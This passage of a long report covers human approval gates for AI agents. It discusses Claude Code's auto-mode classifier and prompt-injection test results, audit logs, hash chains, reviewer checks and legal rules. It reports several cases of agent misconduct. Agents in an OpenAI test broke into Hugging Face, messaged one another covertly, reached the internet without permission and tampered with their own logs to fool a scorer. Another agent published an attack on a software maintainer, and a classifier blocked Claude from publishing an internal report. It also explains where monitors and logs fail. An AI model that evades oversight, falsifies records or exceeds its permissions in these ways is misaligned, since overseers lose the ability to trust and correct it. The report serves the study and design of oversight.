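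Operators also have to check that the Lean proof matches the paper they release with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the paper on OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid motion claims more at one step than the accompanying Lean code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led that study, thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The result can therefore be correct while the paper contains an error that Lean could not detect because it checks only the code.

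### How auto mode judges an action

A true finding can still be unsafe to release, for example if it contains a password or is going to the wrong people. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that replaces most permission prompts, looks for this kind of danger. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

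Auto mode applies fixed rules first. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect those changes later. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the next check.

Fixed rules can't make every check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that Claude Code's permission rules can match a command, a file's location or a web domain, but not content. These rules therefore can't enforce an instruction like "never commit secrets".

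Everything the rules don't settle goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. It makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreaching ones. With both passes, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones. The second pass makes sense for a programmer who wants few interruptions. At an approval gate, the first pass might work better alone, because a false alarm there only means a person reads the message.

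The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hides the material the agent has read because it might contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't compare a claim with its source. If an agent emailed a maintainer about a crash that never happened, the classifier would not have the test results that could expose the error.

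Before Claude uploads code or proposes a change to a project, auto mode's classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session.

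Checking the destination matters in cases like one where Claude first tried to upload an internal report to an internal drive, then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish. A filter that read only the text could not have distinguished the two attempts.

Apollo Research, one of two outside firms that have tested auto mode for Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

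Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection:

| Model | Automated review | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | Off | 0.09% |
| Anthropic's latest models | On | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | On (OpenAI's version) | 5.83% |

Anthropic's models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks without auto mode, so its perfect score is limited evidence that automated review helps. The OpenAI results are better evidence, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with automated review on. OpenAI has updated its reviewer since the test.

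### Whether to release it here and now

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

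Software can check consent more reliably when people record it in a form the software can look up. Maintainers who sign up for unreviewed reports have given clear permission, and a release service can check whether a recipient is on the sign-up list. The list doesn't show whether they would also welcome a report about a neighbouring project, so somebody has to ask them. Finding the right recipient can also be difficult. Dolan-Gavitt's team reported 174 flaws from a mass scan and had about 650 more issues waiting, because tracking down maintainers and sending the reports was the hardest part to automate.

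Software can also enforce a release date, or hold a report until a fix is available. But a person still has to choose the date, as OpenAI's mathematics release shows. One day after publishing the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

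A machine could easily apply Townsend's rule by releasing the results that Lean accepts and holding the others. The rule would have held back more than half the collection, since only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had labelled the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unverified ones might contain errors. For readers who wanted the ideas quickly, publishing everything with that warning may have been better than making them wait.

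Lean could not have been used to decide how much to release at once, either. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of summaries overwhelming. OpenAI could have shown the work to a few experts first, but UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians recommended against this, citing unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. OpenAI nevertheless gave the Yang-Mills proof to chosen physicists first. I have less sympathy with the panel's position because early access also catches errors before publication.

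A filter can detect a person's name in a draft and hold the draft for review, but judging whether the text is fair to that person is harder. Software could have confirmed the speed figures in the blog post about Scott Shambaugh without detecting that the post was an attack on him. If a rule automatically releases a damaging message, the person who wrote the rule is still responsible, because they approved the message in advance without reading it.

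### When the reviewer shares the agent's errors

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 10% of an agent's findings are wrong and a reviewer misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of all findings are wrong and get past the reviewer. If half the agent's errors instead come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so the figure rises to 5.5%.

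Asking the same model again may not catch its errors. Venturim and colleagues ran each of their two AI judges three times, and each gave the same answer every time on at least 96 of the 98 items, so most of their errors recurred in every run. The two models made different kinds of error. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, 17.9% of the results that the system reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, the system never made that error, but it recognised only about half of the results that were fully formalised. An operator could accept a result only when both models agree and send the rest to a person.

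Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another to judge them. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed each other's work, and the human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Models from different companies may still share errors if they learned from similar material, so their reviews may not be independent. A hidden random value is a more independent check because the code only compares values and does not assess whether the agent's account is plausible.

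### Earned autonomy

Under earned autonomy, an operator at first approves every release, then relaxes the rule as the agent builds a good record. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins similarly recommends that HackerOne's customers judge AI tools as they would people, by the quality of their reports.

Users often grant autonomy without a record. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in effect allowed almost any command.

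An agent's track record has to be long to be useful. If its last *n* releases contained no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*, provided future releases resemble past ones. Fifty clean releases therefore show only that the rate is probably below 6%.

How low the rate needs to be depends on the damage. In the invented example from the cost test, review costs $50 and a careful reviewer catches 90% of bad reports:

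| Loss from one bad report | Error rate below which review stops paying | Clean releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2.8% | About 110 |
| $20,000 | 0.28% | About 1,100 |
| $1 million | 0.0056% | About 54,000 |

An operator that sends ten reports a week would need about 11 weeks to justify dropping review in the first case, two years in the second and a century in the third. An agent can therefore realistically earn autonomy for routine bug reports, but hardly ever for releases that could do severe damage.

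The record must also count errors that reviewers missed. If 6% of an agent's reports are bad and reviewers catch only 13.6% of those, the agent will appear to have an error rate of 0.8%. The operator should base the record on recipients' verdicts or careful audits, not on a count of approvals.

An agent's past record is weaker evidence after its model changes, and Cloudflare warns that providers can alter a model's behaviour even within one version. A clean record is also weak evidence that the agent can resist prompt injection, since an attacker may not have tried yet. An operator that relaxes approval should therefore keep auditing a random sample and restore full approval after a serious error or a major change to the agent.

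Autonomy should extend only to decisions the agent has been making. If a person chose the recipient and date for all 1,100 of its clean reports, the record supports trusting the agent's findings, but the operator has no evidence yet that it can make those choices well.

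## What should an audit log record, and what can it prevent?

An operator that lets an agent earn autonomy needs a reliable record of what the agent released, who approved it and how each release turned out. An audit log can supply that record and reveal reviewers who approve without reading. The log can't stop a bad release unless somebody reads the log in time and can act.

### What to record

For the flaw report in the image library example, the company's log might contain:

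| Field | Example entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for memory errors in version 4.2 of the library | The system that assigns work |
| Agent and model | The exact version of each | The program that starts the agent |
| Sources read | 214 code files and two old bug reports | The service that supplies the files |
| Tools used | Code search and the validator | The tools themselves |
| Exact output | Version 7 of the email, its attachment and their hash | The approval gate |
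| Destination | The project's private security address | The release service |
| Evidence shown | Records of both crashes, open for four seconds | The review page |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 12, who signed in with a passkey | The sign-in service |
| Decision | Approved | The approval gate |
| Time | Held at 09:50, approved at 10:00, sent at 10:01 | The gate and the release service |
| Later correction | The maintainers called it an ordinary bug | Whoever handles replies |

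The entry for evidence shows whether a reviewer ignored a failed test or never saw it. Without the last entry, a report that the maintainers downgraded would still look like a success.

An audit log can easily omit where an agent sent its findings. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to prove who they are and what they may do. The draft requires logs to record at least seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reviews a later version and points out that this minimum does not include details such as the recipient. A log could therefore comply if it showed that the agent had permission to send an email but not who received it.

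An audit log should also show when each entry was written, because an entry written after the action could describe a check that nobody made. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that marks each entry as written before, during or after the action. When the system refuses an agent's decision or refers it to a person, it must write the entry before anything happens.

### Why the agent must not keep the log

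An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the incident, found that the agents' work included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were trying to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their test problems legitimately.

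Logs can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's model, call its tools and usually write its log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the logs were missing tool requests the model had made, and each log looked complete.

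Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. An AI model judged the frameworks from their source code, and a model from a different company also found none.

The operator should therefore run the log as a separate service, on a machine the agent can't log in to. The agent can still send notes to the log, such as its reason for choosing a recipient, as long as the service labels them as the agent's statements and never lets the agent change them.

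### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An employee with administrator access may be able to change the log even if the agent can't. A hash chain makes such a change detectable because each entry includes the hash of the previous one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Here is a chain of three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

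| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:50: the gate holds version 7 | None | 4c1a |
| 2 | 10:00: reviewer 12 approves version 7 after four seconds | 4c1a | 9e07 |
| 3 | 10:01: the release service sends version 7 | 9e07 | b35d |

The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If the reviewer's manager later changes "four seconds" to "four minutes" in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates that entry's hash will get 61f2 instead of 9e07 and see that the entry was edited.

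The manager could replace 9e07 with 61f2 in entry 2. Entry 3 still contains 9e07 as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer match. The manager could then change entry 3 to match and recalculate its hash, which becomes d8c4. The whole chain then passes the check, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, b35d, can tell that anything changed.

The final hash therefore has to go somewhere the manager can't reach. *aiAuthZ* lets operators copy it to storage that nobody can overwrite or to a public log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, either signs the final hash periodically or deposits it with a separate service. If the company deposits a hash only at midnight, someone could rewrite the day's entries at 11 p.m. without leaving a trace. A high-risk system might make a deposit after every sensitive action.

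Storing the copy on another of its own servers may be enough for the company, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that a maintainer or regulator would still have to trust the company. If they need to rely on the copy, an outside party should hold it.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that they were true or that the log is complete. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's log and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system built on hash chains, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

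Finding a missing event requires a second record from a different source. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's written policy covers emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment on a separate server.

The agent sent one email to a press address after someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the approval server had no matching approval. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. Kasselman and colleagues also do not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorisation.

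Every external email must pass through the firm's mail gateway, which showed four emails with attachments from the agent's account. The agent's log listed only three, although its hash chain was intact. Nobody could tell whether the agent had sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. An operator can avoid that uncertainty by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

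One email disproved the claim, but proving it would require an independent record of every email the agent sent. That record would show that someone approved each email, but not whether they understood it.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record kept outside the harness. Their software compared this record with the agent's log to find events that were missing from the log or invented. It detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The method depends on the second recorder capturing every relevant event. If an agent finds a way to send email without using the gateway, the email could be missing from both records.

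### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic (2026) uses hashes so that it can later show what it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw to attackers now. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it puts the details in a file and publishes the file's SHA-3-512 hash. The file includes the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings, and a separate hash of the demonstration attack. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, and the contents are too long and specific to guess.

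On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries. The newest showed only a date, a hash beginning 7a7d464d and the label "pre-disclosure". Once Anthropic reports a finding to the maintainers, its entry also shows the discovery date and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and the type of bug and normally publishes the hashed file. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

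A match shows that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it calculated the hash. For example, Anthropic can't quietly raise a severity rating after maintainers confirm a serious flaw. If a security firm revises its rating, the page shows both the old and new values.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or first listed it. Garrity found that Anthropic did not update the ledger between publishing it on May 22 and making a bulk update about three months later. An entry dated June that first appeared in that update would prove only that Anthropic had the finding by then. To establish an earlier date, an outsider would need a saved copy of the ledger or a timestamp from an independent service.

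Saved copies would also let outsiders check Anthropic's promise never to remove a hash. Without that promise, a company could publish hashes for a thousand guesses and later keep only the ones that proved correct. Outsiders can count the withdrawn entries, but if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, they see only the hash and the date and can't learn what was wrong.

The hashes don't guarantee that the rest of the site is accurate. Garrity found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but only 70 in the site's separate CVE list. The ledger also doesn't show who approved each report or what evidence they had, so Anthropic would still need an internal audit log to record this.

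### Does a log prevent misuse?

An audit log can help prevent a bad release if someone reads it before the release, or if the prospect of review deters whoever is responsible. Otherwise it only helps people work out afterwards what happened.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that around May 26 an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a server meant for software packages, and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

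After another alert on July 5, staff discovered that the server had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

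People read some of these warnings, so keeping more logs would not have been enough. The staff who saw the June alert knew about the message board but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. An operator can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which events suspend an agent's work and who may restart it. An attempt to send data out by an unapproved route would be a sensible trigger.

However, OpenAI was judging these warnings with hindsight. Its account describes the signals that turned out to matter and leaves out any harmless alerts that staff may have been handling at the same time. Stopping tests at every alert would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

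The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages, according to METR and Redwood Research, far more than an on-call engineer could read. Software can read logs much faster. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But those records came from runs already known to be dangerous, so the test doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

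An audit log is more likely to deter employees, who could lose their jobs, than agents. The agents at OpenAI altered their records because they expected a scorer to examine them. A log is also unlikely to deter an operator who controls it and wants to misuse an agent.

### Checking the reviewers

Managers can use a log to identify reviewers who approve releases without examining them. The clearest sign is a short decision time. A 600-word report takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who approves it after four seconds can't have read it on the review page. They may have read it earlier elsewhere, which is why the log should record when they opened each document. But reviewers who know that managers check these times can leave a page open while they do something else.

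Rejection rates are harder to interpret. Suppose, as in the cost test, that 6% of an agent's reports are bad and a careful reviewer rejects 90% of those, or about 5.4% of all reports. The chance of rejecting none of *n* reports is 0.946^*n*, which is about one in three for 20 reports but one in 66,000 for 200. A reviewer who approves 200 in a row is therefore almost certainly missing errors, unless the agent makes far fewer than the operator believes.

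Planted errors can separate those two explanations. The table shows three invented reviewers, with the planted errors left out of the rejection counts.

| Reviewer | Typical decision time | Reports rejected | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | 0 of 200 | 1 of 20 | Approves without reading |
| B | 6 minutes | 0 of 200 | 18 of 20 | Reads carefully, and the agent rarely errs |
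| C | 5 seconds | 60 of 200 | 19 of 20 | Rejects anything that looks doubtful |

A manager who looked only at rejections would treat A and B alike, and one who looked only at planted errors would rate C highest. A second person should examine some of the reports C rejected to find out whether C is rejecting good work.

Operators should also test the people who read the logs. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether agents' logs had been altered. Three people read each log, and by majority vote they identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The researchers had designed the alterations to be hard to spot, so people would probably notice clumsier changes more often. Still, an auditor with only one log may have nothing to compare a false entry with.

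### The risks of keeping everything

A log that contains everything an agent read and wrote is valuable to a thief. The security company's log would include every flaw the company had found but not yet reported, along with files that trigger those flaws. It might also contain passwords, clients' documents and personal details the agent came across.

One precaution is to leave the most dangerous material out of the log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log an identifier or hash for an access token (a digital pass that lets software use a service) instead of the token itself. Sharif would exclude raw personal data and store hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs.

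A hash does not always hide short or predictable information. Someone who suspects that an entry refers to a particular email address can hash that address and check whether the result matches the hash in the log. Hashes also can't replace the original text in an investigation. If a maintainer complains that a report was misleading, the investigator needs to read the report.

A better compromise is to encrypt the full text, restrict who can read it and delete it after a fixed period. *aiAuthZ* erases old contents and adds an entry recording the erasure, but it keeps the contents' hashes and the decisions about them, so the chain still passes its check. The company could then confirm that a maintainer's copy of an old email was genuine, but it could no longer recover the email from its own log.

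*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the log's contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events. With a system like this, the company could show a maintainer the record of one report without exposing other, unreported flaws.

How long the company should keep a record depends on the material. It should keep the exact text of a flaw report at least until the flaw is public and the maintainers have had time to dispute the report. After a much shorter time, it could delete most of the web pages the agent read and keep only those that support the finding.

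Records about reviewers need protection too. Sharif recommends identifying people by a role or pseudonym. A small group could keep the list that links pseudonyms to names, so that an investigator could still find out who approved a harmful release.

### Are there standards for agents' logs?

By the end of September 2026, the main standards for these logs were still drafts. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had taken up Kasselman and colleagues' draft. Sharif's more detailed format was an individual proposal.

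According to a draft audit architecture at the IETF, existing logs often record isolated events but don't consistently show what the user intended or who passed authority to whom. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposes a group to work on this problem.

Two draft standards cover logging for AI systems in general. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an international standard, then in its final draft, that sets common requirements for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European draft EN 18229-1, which was awaiting approval, is meant to support the EU's AI Act. According to VDE, a German technology association, it covers how to choose which events to log and how to monitor a system in use.

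These efforts may still not cover approval gates. Zhao notes that draft documentation guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for describing a gate. An operator that wants checkable approvals must therefore itself specify what each approval covers and which independent record would confirm it.

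## Who is answerable, and what do the rules require?

An approval record can show who released a finding, but not what that person has to answer for. Few laws require anyone to approve what an agent releases. The strictest rules come from the people who receive agents' work, some of whom refuse anything a person has not checked.

### What recipients demand

LLVM adopted its policy after seeing more low-quality contributions written with language models during 2025. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires a human author to vouch for the value of each contribution and confirm that it deserves a reviewer's time. That person counts as the author and is fully accountable for the contribution, however much of the work a machine did.

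LLVM can't check whether contributors have read the code they submit, but it expects them to answer questions about it during review. This is a more useful test than a signature, because someone who approved the code without reading it will struggle to explain it. That person could ask an AI for the answers, though LLVM discourages this. If a contribution seems to take more time than it is worth, maintainers can ask the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion.

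Human approval isn't always enough. LLVM forbids AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue", even if a person reviews the result, because it keeps those issues for newcomers to learn from. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had picked the same kind of issue at matplotlib.

As of late November 2026, HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* bans fully autonomous "hackbots", the company's name for AI tools that look for security flaws. Human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential flaw before submitting it, and operators are responsible for their hackbots. The ban once sounded temporary. Prins wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots*, which announced the company's first principles for these tools, that they must not be fully autonomous "yet". The *Code of Conduct* omits that word. The omission doesn't prove that HackerOne has ruled out autonomous submissions for good, but the company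 kept the ban even as agents became much better at finding flaws.

On HackerOne, someone who submits unverified reports on a large scale can expect a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third. By comparison, unprofessional behaviour normally leads to a 12-month ban only at the fifth offence. Researchers also need explicit approval from the organisation that received a report before making any details public, even if the organisation has already fixed the flaw or closed the report.

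HackerOne doesn't apply the same rule to itself, since its agents close many reports without a person looking at them. Lee says the company expanded these closures gradually, and only after the agents proved more accurate than its existing baseline. The difference is defensible because an organisation can reopen a closed report, but a maintainer can't recover the hours spent on a bad one.

Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounty programmes, also holds the human researcher responsible for each report, but its penalties depend more on results. It announced them after its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. A researcher with ten invalid reports must prove their identity before submitting more. If the ten were consecutive, Bugcrowd reviews the account and may suspend it for 30 days if the researcher relied on automation without checking its output properly. Researchers can therefore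 choose how to check their findings, but Bugcrowd's staff must handle ten bad reports before these penalties apply.

Bugcrowd suspects that some of the flood of reports came from security companies training AI systems. It thinks they sent vague reports from several fake accounts and used its verdicts to teach their systems which findings were valid. Requiring human approval wouldn't stop this kind of deliberate misuse.

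GitHub welcomes AI tools in its bounty programme, but researchers must validate what the tools produce and include a working demonstration of the attack. GitHub also publishes a list of findings it won't accept and closes reports of them as "not applicable". This can hurt a researcher's reputation on HackerOne, so researchers have a reason to check each finding against the programme's rules.

All these rules are conditions for taking part. A project can refuse a contribution and a bounty company can ban an account, but neither can do much about an operator whose agent publishes on the operator's own website. A sender's own promise is weaker still, because the sender can change it. One example is Anthropic's promise that its vulnerability reports will generally reflect human review.

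### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight and logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk areas. Some AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, are high-risk too.

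An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk. One that looks for software flaws, writes mathematics papers or emails charities usually would not, even if it works without supervision, since acting independently doesn't make a system high-risk.

The four most relevant articles distinguish a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it. An agent's operator is usually the deployer.

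- **Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report called the Singapore Consensus, explain that an overseer must be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Article 12** requires that the systems can record events automatically.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months.
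- **Article 26** requires deployers to do the same, and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before release. A deployer might satisfy it by giving someone who watches the system the power to stop it. The Act comes closer to requiring this approval when a system does remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in street-camera footage. At least two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

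None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the areas listed above, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

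### When reviewed text needs no label

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which mentions human review, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The European Commission confirms that Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, and the amendments did not delay paragraph 4.

The deployer can leave out the disclosure if two conditions are met. The text must have undergone "a process of human review or editorial control", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

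The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50 in July. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they require a substantive review rather than a cursory check. If AI materially changes the text after a person has signed it off, the exception no longer applies. An approval gate's hashes and logs could help a publisher prove that it met both requirements.

The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly, including consumer safety and scientific developments that are open to public debate. An agent's public warning about a flaw in a popular product might therefore need a label, but a private report to the product's maintainers would not, because the operator isn't publishing it to inform the public.

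This rule requires disclosure, not accuracy. An operator can comply by labelling an article that nobody has read, and a false article needs no label if somebody reviewed it properly and missed the error. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a hobbyist whose agent writes a blog may have no duty to label the posts.

### Can an operator blame the agent?

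In California, an operator can no longer defend a civil case by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defense narrow but targeted.

It is narrow because it removes one defence without making anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. If a maintainer sued the operator of an agent that had published a false attack, the operator couldn't avoid liability by showing that the agent wrote the post alone. The operator could still argue that nobody would expect an agent that fixes scientific software to attack a maintainer, though that argument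 is weaker since the matplotlib case.

Courts do not yet appear to have ruled on harm caused by something an agent published without approval. The closest cases concern chatbot answers and search summaries that contained false statements about people.

Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* describes a Georgia case that OpenAI won in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. The court held that OpenAI's warnings about mistakes would keep a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, partly because the company was working hard to reduce such errors.

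A Munich court took a much stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction, according to a report relayed by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. Maintainers make much the same complaint about unchecked flaw reports. The ruling may not last, since MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting it.

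In the United States, Google also failed in July 2026 to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI made about him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google must now defend the case. The ruling did not find Google liable.

The Georgia ruling would probably give less protection to someone whose agent emails strangers or publishes posts. A ChatGPT user sees OpenAI's warnings, but the reader of an agent's blog post may not know that an AI wrote it. US law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, but The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this protection shouldn't cover a company whose AI composes the false statement.

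These cases did not require dividing fault among several companies, because OpenAI and Google each built and ran their own system. An agent's operator often uses another company's model and a third party's software. Assembly Bill 316 lets each defendant argue that the others were partly at fault, so a court would have to decide each one's share.

Approval could help or hurt an operator in such a case. US defamation law generally requires a public figure to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who approved an accusation knowing it was false would be in a worse position than one who never read it. But a court might consider it negligent, or even reckless, to let an agent publish accusations that nobody has read.

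### What guidance adds

Governments have addressed agents more directly in voluntary guidance. In its 2026 framework, Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and names four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that users set. According to Bengio and colleagues, IMDA also recommends running an agent's off switch on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. A Chinese framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems.

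The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. In a companion report on agents, Bengio and colleagues conclude that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions. They recommend that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. They also accept monitoring, batch review, AI-assisted oversight and earned autonomy.

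An operator could follow this advice and still have a person approve every release, since sending a flaw report is an obvious point for a person to intervene. The advice and the rule conflict only when there are too many releases to approve one by one.

The companion report also covers possible attacks on the approver. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Showing reviewers the exact output would help against misleading summaries, but not much against attempts to wear them down.

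The Consensus reflects broad agreement among experts, but it is not binding. Its contributors present it as a statement of research priorities rather than a policy document, and they say methods for attributing responsibility when agents fail are "still nascent".

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a person approve a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' own rules | Conditions for taking part | Often |
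| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally no, but people must be able to step in |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Binding | No, but unreviewed text on matters of public interest needs a label |
| California's Assembly Bill 316 | Binding | No, but an operator can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | At significant checkpoints |
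| Singapore Consensus | Voluntary | At set points that depend on the risk |

### Does a signature make anyone responsible?

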